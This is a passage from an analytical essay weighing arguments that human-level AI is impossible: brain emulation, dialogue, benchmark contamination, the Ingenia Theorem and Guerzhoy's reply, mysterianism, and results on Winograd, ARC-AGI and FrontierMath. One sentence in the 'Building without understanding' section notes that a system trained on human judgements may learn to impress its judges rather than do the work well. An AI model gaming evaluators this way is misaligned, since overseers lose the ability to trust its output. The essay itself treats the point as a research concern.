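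### Copying a brain and matching its abilities

The first step of the argument is that engineers can build AGI only by emulating the human brain. Rapaport compares the argument to saying that people could reach the Moon only by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough. The second claim is true, but the first is false because people reached the Moon by rocket.

Landgrebe and Smith defend their focus on the human case by arguing that other definitions of intelligence are too loose. They criticise, for example, defining it as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. By that standard, they say, the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, is intelligent because it manages to reproduce in a compost heap. This is a good reason to measure machines by human tasks, but it doesn't show that a machine must do those tasks the way a brain does.

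Simon distinguishes a copy of one particular system from a new system of the same type. Forecasters may be unable to predict exactly where and when a hurricane now at sea will reach land, but they can still build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, it may never be possible to build a program that predicts what a certain person will say next year, but AGI only requires a system that has human-level intelligence and need not resemble anyone in particular.

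This distinction also answers the argument from chaos. Rapaport quotes their claim that an approximation of a complex system must fail because its results deviate exponentially from reality. If an error doubles every day, an error of one part in a billion grows to the size of the whole quantity in about 30 days, since 2³⁰ is roughly a billion. A weather simulation therefore can't usefully predict the weather on a particular day next month, but its storms may still be realistic. Likewise, a simulated lawyer might soon say different things from the lawyer she was copied from but still argue just as well.

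Landgrebe and Smith might argue instead that intelligence requires a complex system, whether or not that system copies a brain. Simon replies that some software seems to have the relevant features. He mentions the Game of Life, in which simple rules applied to a grid of cells produce elaborate changing patterns, and neural networks, whose parameters change during training in ways that can be non-ergodic and close to chaotic. Landgrebe and Smith answer that a program whose output resembles that of a complex system is still a logic system. But capability depends on output, so a close enough resemblance would be enough.

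Simon also suggests networks of living neurons grown in a laboratory. These are complex systems by any definition, yet people can make them without a complete mathematical model of how they work, just as they make many other things they do not fully understand.

### The prediction about conversation

The most testable part of the theory concerns conversation. In the 2019 paper, Landgrebe and Smith argued that AGI requires the ability to talk with people about an open-ended variety of topics, without the person having to make special efforts because the other party is a machine. They described three obstacles that they considered insurmountable:

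- Human dialogue does not meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model.
- Conversations vary as much as human culture does, so nobody could ever collect enough examples to train a machine.
- Much of what people mean is implicit, and a machine cannot fully work it out from the words.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith wrote in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that no program had come close to emulating dialogue, despite decades of effort from ELIZA in the 1960s to Siri and Alexa. *In Our Own Image* (2024) notes that ChatGPT was released a few months after the book came out in August 2022.

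In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Participants had five minutes to converse with a person and a program, and then picked which one was human. When OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it over the real person 73% of the time. They picked ELIZA 23% of the time.

This result does not refute the claim that no machine will master dialogue in its full generality. A five-minute conversation with a stranger tests less than a long negotiation or a friendship would, and a program can seem human without being very intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith had already written in 2019, before this result, that passing the test as Turing described it was not a useful criterion for AGI.

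GPT-4.5's performance does count against the obstacles as Landgrebe and Smith described them. The model learned from a finite collection of text, and its developers had no complete theory of conversation. If the variety of human dialogue made adequate training data unobtainable, it should have failed quickly when strangers could raise any topic. Landgrebe and Smith can say that machines will still fail in longer or more demanding conversations, but that would be a claim about the limits of this method, and those limits can't be worked out from the three obstacles.

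### Benchmark contamination

Landgrebe and Smith distrust the evidence from benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. A model may have seen the questions or answers during training, a problem called contamination, in which case its score partly measures memory.

Landgrebe and Smith's main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems taken from real software projects. A solution counts as correct if it passes the project's own tests. Leading models eventually scored near 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on this subset. Landgrebe and Smith recount that OpenAI's staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected working solutions. The staff also found that models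 from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions without looking them up.

Contamination raises a model's score, and a test that rejects working solutions lowers it. So the audit shows that the scores were unreliable, but not how far they overstated the models' true ability.

Landgrebe and Smith also cite SWE-bench Pro, a test designed to limit contamination. Leading models scored roughly 23% on it, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer test has longer and harder problems, which explains some of the gap. The 23% score dates from the test's release in 2025, so it is a poor guide to models of late 2026.

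Landgrebe and Smith cite other studies that found similar problems. When researchers hid wrong answers from multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could guess the missing answers, which is hard to explain unless the models had already seen the questions. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous responses, some developers privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see these as cases of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

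They concede that none of this proves their thesis that no machine will ever achieve AGI. An audit shows only that a particular test was faulty, and a faulty test cannot establish whether a model has or lacks an ability.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail tests whose material is constantly renewed and kept out of training by developers, because, they argue, machines cannot cope with sequences of words absent from their training data. Taken literally, that claim is already false, since many of the sentences people type to a chatbot are new and it often responds sensibly. If they mean sequences of a new kind, they need to explain how different a sequence has to be. In the same paper they acknowledge that models continue to show measurable, though more modest, performance on tests that resist contamination. A system that could only repeat its training data should score close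 to zero on such tests.

### Progress in brain emulation

The evidence from brain emulation is more favourable to them. *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous reader's review of the book, pointed out that scientists had mapped all the connections among the roundworm's 302 neurons and still could not model its behaviour. Such a map leaves out a great deal. According to the review, a single neuron contains 100,000 different types of RNA molecule, and researchers have used entire artificial neural networks to imitate the computations of one biological neuron.

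The reviewer was still unconvinced by the book, partly because the brain does many things besides thinking, and nobody knows how many of its processes an emulation of intelligence would have to include. Work on fruit flies suggests that some of the detail can be left out. In 2024 researchers published a map of an adult fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the fly's wiring to build a computer model in which each neuron simply adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones the fly needs in order to start feeding.

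That is a long way from reproducing everything a fly does, and a human brain, which nobody has emulated, has about 600,000 times as many neurons. If emulation were the only route to AGI, this would be a serious reason for doubt, though not a proof of impossibility. But the developers of GPT-4.5 produced a system that could hold the kind of conversation Landgrebe and Smith had thought machines could not hold, and they did it without emulating a brain.

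## The argument that learning human intelligence is computationally intractable

Another impossibility argument targets learning from examples, the method that produced GPT-4.5. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that no method can learn to behave as people do without an astronomical amount of time or data. They assume that thought is a form of computation and that a program that behaves like a person could exist, but they deny that engineers could find such a program by training a system on human behaviour. If they are right, the third premise of the case for possibility fails for the method that AI companies now use.

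### Hard problems and easy cases

Computer scientists measure how hard a problem is by how quickly the time needed to solve it grows with the size of the input, n. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of n, such as n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million steps, which a modern computer completes in a fraction of a second. An algorithm that tries all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of 100 yes-or-no choices would need about 40 trillion years at a billion combinations a second.

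NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One example is satisfiability (SAT). Given a set of conditions such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carol stays away", is there a guest list that meets them all? Checking a guest list is quick, but nobody knows a quick way to find one in every case. SAT is also NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

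NP-hardness describes a problem's worst case. If every condition on the list mentions only two guests, the problem becomes 2-SAT, which a computer can solve quickly however long the list is. So the fact that SAT is NP-hard does not show that a particular list is hard.

Learning problems vary in the same way. Suppose someone wants to learn a function that takes 20 bits (zeros and ones) and answers yes or no. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs. If the function could be anything at all, knowing its value for every input but one reveals nothing about the last, so the learner has to see all 1,048,576 values. But suppose she knows that the function is a parity, which depends only on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd:

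f(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₂₀x₂₀ (mod 2).

The only unknowns are the 20 coefficients, each either 0 or 1. Every example gives her one equation, so 20 independent examples are enough to work out the whole function.

She also needs a suitable method. Gradually improving a guess may get her nowhere, because a guess with all but one of the right bits agrees with the function only half the time. *The subset parity learning problem* compares this kind of learning to a treasure hunt with a box that says "warmer" or "colder" almost entirely at random. She can avoid this difficulty by solving the equations. A learning method's inductive bias is the set of built-in assumptions that make it favour some patterns over others.

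### The AI-by-Learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. They describe each situation s as a string of n bits and each behaviour b as a string of m bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set that people might display in situation s. A distribution D determines how often each pair (s, b) occurs.

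Ingenia can draw sample pairs from D, and she has a limit K on the length of the program she can store. She has to find a program within that limit, for an algorithm A, that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the probability that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like. ε(n) is the margin over chance, and δ(n) is the probability that Ingenia succeeds. Both can be small, but for large n they must stay above 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. For example, if there are two possible behaviours, only one of which is human-like, and ε(n) = 1/n, then for n = 100 A must pick the human-like one at least 51% of the time.

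Ingenia works under much better conditions than real engineers do. Her data contain no errors, she can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent, and a suitable algorithm is guaranteed to exist. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if even this version of the problem is intractable, the real one must be too.

### The proof

The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has nothing to do with human cognition. It involves a distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, and a size limit k. One of two things is guaranteed to be true:

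- Some efficient program of size at most k predicts y from x every time.
- No program of size at most k, however slow, predicts y with a probability above ½ + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The margin in the second case is tiny for large n. If n is 10,000 and c is ½, it is 1/2¹⁰⁰. The task is to decide which case holds. This may sound easy, because the two cases are so different, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is NP-hard. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue as follows:

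1. Suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, set K = k, and let M learn from the samples.
3. Test the algorithm that M produces on new samples, and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the most accurate algorithm.
5. If that algorithm does clearly better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

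If a perfect program exists, M will very probably find an algorithm that beats chance in at least one of the runs. If none exists, no program within the size limit can beat chance by a noticeable margin. So M could be used to solve an NP-hard problem quickly. Assuming that no fast method exists for such a problem, even with the help of random numbers, M cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

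They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which may look human but will be wrong in exponentially many situations. They also argue that engineers could not get round the theorem by building separate models of language, perception and reasoning and then joining them. If both steps were tractable, building the whole would be tractable too, which the theorem rules out.

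### Whether human behaviour is the worst case

The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the second step. M is supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the proof gives it samples from an arbitrary distribution that a program can sample efficiently. A method could work on human behaviour and fail on these other distributions.

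The proof is valid if AI-by-Learning requires a method that works for every distribution, which is how the paper's appendix defines it. But under that definition, the theorem shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern an efficient program could produce. Computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in the 1980s that some such patterns are unlearnable.

Suppose Ingenia already had a program that behaves like a person. She could hand it over without looking at any data. That would solve the problem for human behaviour but wouldn't help with Perfect-vs-Chance. The example shows that NP-hardness is a property of a whole family of learning problems, and that a single member may be easy, though it gives no method for obtaining the program.

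Guerzhoy also points out that the proof uses no facts about people. If it worked, it would also show that no computer can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Yet Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network to do this in 2012. Guerzhoy allows for a remote possibility that the task really is intractable despite their success. But the proof would also apply to sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which is certainly easy to learn.

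Real data have structure. Neighbouring points in a photograph tend to have similar colours, and people's chess moves follow the rules of chess. Krizhevsky and his colleagues used a convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns in every part of a picture. This inductive bias suits photographs, because a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the frame. The bias would not help with arbitrary data, and the no-free-lunch theorems imply that no learning method is best for every problem.

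Protein folding is another example. Predicting a protein's folded shape is NP-hard in general, but *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* argues that natural proteins are a tiny, highly structured subset of possible proteins, built from a few thousand families of shapes. On this account, the AI system AlphaFold succeeded by exploiting that structure, and the general problem is still as hard as before.

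Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because they gave Ingenia favourable conditions. Guerzhoy replies that they made her task easier in some ways but may have made it harder in another, by requiring her to cope with arbitrary distributions.

### Attempts to repair the proof

Guerzhoy considers how someone might show that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst case. One idea is that people can follow any algorithm, and van Rooij and colleagues themselves say that a person with pen and paper can in principle compute anything computable. Human behaviour would then include the outputs of cryptographic hash functions, which scramble a message so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly recover it. A learner who saw only the messages and the scrambled results might never discover the rule.

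But people have little working memory, so they usually write down the intermediate steps of a long calculation. Guerzhoy thinks learning may become easier if the data include these steps. Leaving them out can create a task that nobody would expect an intelligent system to do. For example, neither an AI system nor another person could learn to predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret random key. The complicated procedures that people carry out probably also exist as computer code, which a system could learn from directly.

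Repairing the argument would require a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij and colleagues think it matters that they consider only distributions that a program can sample efficiently. He answers that a great many of these distributions look nothing like human behaviour.

He does not claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is tractable. Nobody has shown that the structure of human behaviour makes it so, and he accepts that people may never discover an inductive bias good enough for AGI. His criticism therefore leaves the question as open as it was before the theorem.

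### How its supporters have used the theorem

A report on the Dutch-language site Neerlandistiek (2024) about a talk van Rooij gave that year states the theorem more cautiously, saying that learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This version is compatible with Guerzhoy's reply, since an inductive bias is an assumption about which models to favour.

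Most of their public claims have been stronger. When the paper came out, the trade publication Computable reported that there would never be enough computing power to create human-level AGI by machine learning. In 2026 van Rooij and Guest published *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, which warns psychologists about the risks of using AI in their research. In Radboud University's press release for it, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij cites their earlier research to claim that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition" and would not get close even with astronomical resources. This goes beyond the 2024 paper's claim about the next few decades, and a worst-case theorem doesn't support either claim.

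Van Rooij and colleagues respond to the apparent success of AI by saying that people have not tested these systems rigorously enough. Some systems do look less human under careful testing, but they also claim that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard of being slightly more human-like than chance. This is implausible for written conversation. Almost every random string of characters is gibberish, so a chatbot that often gives a sensible reply does far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that it does so only in fairly simple situations and that its performance will collapse as complexity increases, but the theorem does not specify how complex situations must be for this to happen.

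### Problems that are hard for everyone

Other arguments from hardness concern particular tasks. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, argue that AI will not make it substantially easier to settle open questions in mathematics. They update an argument from the 1970s, when the mathematician James Lighthill blamed a "combinatorial explosion" of possibilities for the disappointing results of automated theorem proving. The argument runs:

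1. A central goal of mathematics is to find proofs, and the complexity of deciding whether a sentence is provable measures how hard that is.
2. For the standard axioms of mathematics, this problem is not even computable. A program can search through all possible proofs, but if a sentence has no proof, the search may never end.
3. No computer that people can build and use can decide arbitrary instances of so hard a problem.
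4. So AI will not substantially reduce the difficulty of finding proofs.

Dean and Naibo don't think this gives humans an advantage. They say finding proofs will remain difficult for computers for essentially the same reason it is difficult for people. They also take seriously the objection that the questions mathematicians choose to study may be easier, or harder, than arbitrary ones. For instance, a special test shows whether a number of the form 2ᵐ − 1 is prime much faster than general methods do. So even if the argument is sound for arbitrary questions, a machine could still settle far more of the questions that interest mathematicians than they can.

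The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that human-level thought requires solving the frame problem, which is roughly how to work out which of one's beliefs a new event affects. This problem is intractable in general. But Guerzhoy (2026) observes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that nobody claims people always solve it exactly. If people manage with approximate answers in the situations they usually meet, a machine could do the same. Machines can also do better than people on computationally hard problems. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is NP-hard, yet with thousands of cities, computers find much shorter routes than people do.

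Van Rooij and colleagues can avoid part of this objection because they distinguish between running an algorithm and finding it. They allow that every computation in a human mind may be tractable. But they claim that people already have the algorithm, while engineers have to search for it, and that a search can be hard even when its result is easy to use, just as a proof that a student can check in an hour can take years to find.

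Their theorem, however, is about a narrower goal than superintelligence. The algorithm gets credit only for doing what a person might do. A system that found a proof no human would have thought of would fail the test, even though it would be a better mathematician. Engineers can also train systems by rewarding results, such as winning a game or writing a working program, without asking whether a person would have done the same thing.

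The search has also succeeded at least once, since evolution produced people. Guerzhoy argues that if producing creatures with human-level language is intractable, and physical processes produced them on Earth, then either P = NP, so the supposedly hard problems are tractable, or an exponentially unlikely event took place. The second option is possible, because observers would exist only on planets where the event happened, but Guerzhoy finds it much less credible than the first. A simpler explanation is that producing human-level intelligence is not a worst-case problem, in which case P ≠ NP can be true without such an unlikely event.

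Evolution is unlikely to have produced human intelligence by blind search. Even 10⁵⁰ trials, a deliberately generous figure, would be too few to try every string of 167 bits, and the human genome contains billions of bits. Slightly better brains helped animals survive, so evolution could build on small improvements. This means the problem had a structure that a search could exploit.

Evolution took billions of years and had a whole planet to work with, so its success does not show that engineers can find a solution quickly or with few resources. Human-level intelligence might be tractable in the formal sense and still require more resources than people could ever supply. To show that it does, a critic would need to estimate the resources required to train such a system, which NP-hardness does not provide a way to do.

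## The argument that key faculties cannot be explained

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that a program with human abilities could exist, but think engineers would need far too long to find it. Another argument blames the limits of human understanding. If people can never work out how some part of the mind does its job, perhaps they can never build a machine that does the same job:

1. Humans cannot explain some mental faculty, such as consciousness, common sense or creativity.
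2. People cannot build what they cannot explain.
3. A superintelligence would need that faculty.
4. So people cannot build a superintelligence.

The first premise is a form of mysterianism, the view that humans are by nature unable to explain some feature of the mind, originally consciousness. The philosophers Colin McGinn and Jerry Fodor and the linguist Noam Chomsky have defended similar views about different faculties.

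### McGinn on consciousness

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, McGinn (1989) asks how a brain made of cells that feel nothing can produce conscious experience. He is sure that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains this. But he thinks humans are "cognitively closed" to P, meaning that they cannot form the concepts needed to understand it. Similarly, monkeys presumably cannot grasp the concept of an electron, even though electrons exist.

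McGinn considers whether introspection or study of the brain could reveal P, the property of the brain that would explain consciousness. Introspection acquaints people with their experiences but not with how those experiences depend on the brain. Studying the brain relies on the senses, which present things as laid out in space, and McGinn thinks no spatial property could make the link to consciousness intelligible. Scientists can also infer things they cannot see, but he argues that explaining physical observations of the brain will only ever call for more physical properties of the same general kind. Scientists arrived at the idea of a molecule, for example, by imagining smaller versions of visible objects.

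He adds that people can form concepts only of the kinds of experience they have, so they cannot conceive of what echolocation is like for a bat. A theory that explained how a bat's brain produces that experience would have to use a concept of it, which people lack.

McGinn was writing about consciousness, not the limits of AI. In the same paper he says that language and reasoning with beliefs are more advanced products of evolution than consciousness, but that people understand them better. He later extended his view to other topics, including free will, meaning and knowledge. But his argument is about what people can explain, and a machine might become highly capable without anyone explaining consciousness.

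### Chomsky on problems and mysteries

Chomsky divides unanswered questions into problems, which people could in principle solve, and mysteries, which lie beyond their cognitive abilities. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (Chomsky, 2014), he calls the existence of mysteries a truism. The genes that let humans grow arms also prevent them from growing wings, and he expects mental capacities to be limited in the same way. Rats never learn to run a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, because they lack the concept.

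The physicist David Deutsch has argued that the scientific search for better explanations allows unbounded progress. Chomsky replies that an infinite range can still leave things out. For example, there are infinitely many English sentences, but none of them is Greek. This is a good answer to Deutsch, but it doesn't identify which questions are mysteries. According to *Chomsky's Problem/Mystery Distinction* (2021), one clue Chomsky has suggested is that agreement among investigators is a sign of a human faculty for forming scientific theories.

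Chomsky's own candidate, which he calls the creative aspect of language use, bears more directly on capability than McGinn's. People constantly produce new sentences that suit their circumstances but are not caused by them. Descartes thought no machine could do this. Chomsky sees no sound reason to doubt Descartes's insight, and he thinks people understand the ability little better than they did 500 years ago. But he leaves open whether the ability is a mystery or only an unsolved problem.

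### Fodor on general reasoning

Fodor applied the argument to ordinary thinking. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985), he argues that perception relies on modules, specialised systems that have access to only part of what a person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal to someone who has measured them, because the visual system does not use the measurement. Fodor thinks this isolation makes perception comparatively easy to study.

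Reasoning has no such boundary, since anything a person knows might turn out to matter. Fodor calls it "deeply mysterious". *Yes, it does*, a reply to a book he published in 2000, separates two difficulties:

- Some properties of a thought depend on the thinker's other thoughts. To adapt an example of Fodor's, the news that there will be no wind tomorrow ruins a plan to sail but makes no difference to a plan to walk.
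- A thinker must find the few relevant beliefs among a vast number without checking them all.

Fodor understood computation as operating on symbols according to their form and arrangement, and he concluded that it could not explain this kind of thinking. He thought it could take account of everything a person knows only by processing an implausibly large store of beliefs at once.

In *So How Does the Mind Work?*, Pinker (2005) objects that Fodor's argument is about a Turing machine, which examines one square of tape at a time. Nobody proposes that as a design for the brain, and computation also includes systems that process many things in parallel. Pinker adds that Fodor models everyday inference on science, whose achievements took a whole community thousands of years. *On Fodor's Problem* similarly points out that scientists share their work and rely on books and records, whereas one person's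 train of thought is private and may last only seconds. If everyday thought is less thorough than science, a computational theory has less to explain.

Fodor's claim was also weaker than McGinn's. According to *On Fodor's Problem*, he expected general reasoning to stay mysterious for the foreseeable future, which is compatible with someone explaining it later.

### Whether bafflement shows a limit

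A long record of failure does not prove that a problem is insoluble, and McGinn himself calls such a record "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". In an example from Chomsky's lecture, Bertrand Russell observed in 1927 that nobody could reduce the laws of chemistry to those of physics. That was true of the physics of the time, but quantum theory soon changed physics so much that scientists could unify the two.

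Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, say that McGinn confuses representational closure, where people can never produce a true theory of something, with psychological closure, where they can never find a theory intuitive. Perhaps nobody will ever find quantum superpositions intuitive, but physicists can write down the equations and make accurate predictions. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's evidence, a sense of bewilderment about consciousness, supports at most psychological closure.

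That is a little unfair to McGinn's 1989 paper, which also argues from the way people form concepts. But this argument relies on his claim that no property anyone can imagine perceiving in the brain would remove the mystery of consciousness, which is again a report of what people find intelligible. It also assumes that researchers start from physical observations alone. Researchers compare brain activity with what people say they are experiencing, so their data include facts about consciousness, at least indirectly. Vlerick and Boudry claim to have shown only that McGinn has not located a limit to the human mind, not that no limits exist.

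If he has, that would not help the case that machines can never surpass humans. McGinn thinks a mind that formed its concepts in a very different way might solve the problem easily, though a merely larger human brain would not. Chomsky likewise says that a "differently structured intelligence" might find human mysteries simple. Both therefore allow that some minds could understand things no human can.

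### Building without understanding

The claim that people cannot build what they cannot explain has many counterexamples. Brewers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew it was alive. Doctors prescribed aspirin from 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until the 1970s. Evolution is the most relevant case, because it produced human minds through a process that involved no understanding.

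Training a neural network resembles evolution in this respect. Developers choose the examples and the measure of error, L, but a program sets the network's adjustable numbers, or weights. For each weight w, it calculates how L would change if w increased slightly, then moves w a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. After many repetitions the network may perform the task well, although nobody has specified how it should do so.

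Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined the result in a simple case for *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, on which the sum returns to zero after 112. They then spent considerable effort working out what the network was doing. It had converted the numbers into angles and combined them using trigonometric identities such as

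cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

where w here is a fixed frequency. Nobody had designed this method. The researchers could explain it only after the network already worked, and for most of what large models do there is still no such explanation. Turing had foreseen this in 1950, when he wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

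A defender of the argument can answer that training still needs a target. If nobody can say what common sense or creativity is, nobody can define a measure of error for it or know which examples to collect.

However, people can often recognise success without being able to define it. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is difficult to specify in a formula. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. About 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, were enough to train the robot. An ability can also emerge without being part of the training target. Evolution favoured animals that survived and reproduced, and their descendants include humans, who can do physics.

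Ignorance about a faculty can make it harder to build, especially when people cannot recognise success or can do so only after a long delay. It may take decades to find out whether a new scientific concept is useful, so such concepts are a poor source of feedback for training. Success is even harder to judge with consciousness, since there is no agreed outward sign of it. A machine that learns from human judgements may also learn to impress the judges, and this problem gets worse as its work becomes harder for them to assess.

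### Common sense

Common sense is one faculty that a superintelligence would probably need and that machines might lack. Almost every practical task depends on it. In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into a difficulty when they tried to express it in logic. A program that reasons about actions needs information about what each action leaves unchanged. Painting a block, for example, does not move it. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer might need up to 100,000 statements, one for each pair of an action and a fact it does not affect.

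The original frame problem was how to state in logic that facts persist unless something changes them. Logicians later found compact ways to do this, which dealt with much of the technical difficulty. Fodor meant the wider problem of relevance, and no one has written down a general rule for deciding what is relevant.

Language models deal with relevance without such a rule. A mechanism called attention assigns numerical weights to the earlier words in the text, so that some influence the next step more than others. The model learns how to set these weights during training. A remark on the first page can therefore change how the model continues a sentence on the tenth. This lets a machine draw on widely scattered information without examining every possible connection one by one. It does not explain how people reason, and models sometimes overlook what matters, especially in long texts.

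In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test of common sense. In a typical item, the test-taker must say what "it" refers to in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large." Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, although the grammar stays the same. People answer easily because they know how containers work.

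In a 2016 competition, the best program got 58% of the questions right. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues reported in *WinoGrande* (2019) that a language model reached 90% on the original schemas after training on a large set of similar questions. The best model scored 79% on the paper's own questions, which were more carefully filtered, and people scored 94%.

Davis and Morgenstern, with three other researchers, then published *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023). They accepted that machines had beaten the test but not that the machines had acquired human common sense. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues had already given one reason for caution in *Back to Square One* (2021), which found that some questions contain verbal clues to the answer and that models did much worse when they had to get both versions of a sentence right. With this stricter scoring and no special training,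 the models of the time did about as well as guessing.

The critics are right that a short question about a pronoun tests very little of common sense. It does not show whether a system would notice something odd in a kitchen or foresee how a plan could go wrong. But their complaint is about what a high score proves, and it gives no reason to think that machines cannot have common sense. People who expected machines to fail the schemas until someone explained common sense were mistaken.

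### Forming new concepts

Someone might say that language models succeed only by reusing concepts from human writing. The computer scientist François Chollet wanted a test for which such knowledge would be little help. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets, and introduces a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by filling in closed shapes or extending lines until they hit an obstacle. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic notions, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

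Language models did badly for years. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024 a preview of o3, an OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before answering, scored 76%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5%.

The foundation has meanwhile made the series harder. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 (2025) require solvers to combine several rules. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces puzzles with small interactive environments like video games. They come without instructions, so a player has to discover by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the environments. At release, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July.

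OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then received two very different scores on the same day in September. The difference lay in the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and manages its record of what has happened. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports:

| Harness | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| Standard, the same for every developer's model | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter, with OpenAI's own features for managing the record | 99.9% |

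The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models, and says it does not claim that Astra is AGI. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) criticises the use of the higher score. That criticism is fair for comparing companies' models. But whether a machine can form new concepts is a question about the whole system, including the harness, and a person solving a puzzle may also keep notes. On that question, the higher score would be misleading only if the harness supplied knowledge about the games. Even the lower score is hard to reconcile with the claim that machines cannot learn an unfamiliar rule from experience.

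Another criticism is that a correct answer does not show what concept the solver used. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Beger, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) gave models ARC-style puzzles and asked them to state the rule as well as the answer. The best models matched people's accuracy on puzzles presented as text, but their rules relied on superficial features of the grids more often than people's did. Such a rule can give the right answer on one puzzle and fail on a slightly different one. The environments in ARC-AGI-3 are also small, have definite goals and are designed to be solvable, whereas a scientist who needs a new concept has no guarantee that a solution exists.

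### Creativity

Lovelace's objection that a computer cannot originate anything depends on the same link between building and understanding. She wrote that Babbage's machine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". A network that learns its own method of addition is an exception, but a more demanding test is whether a machine can produce something valuable and new to everyone. Mathematics suits this test because experts can check a proof regardless of how it was discovered.

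QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. These are research-level problems, but the mathematicians who set them already knew the answers, so solving them is not enough to refute the argument.

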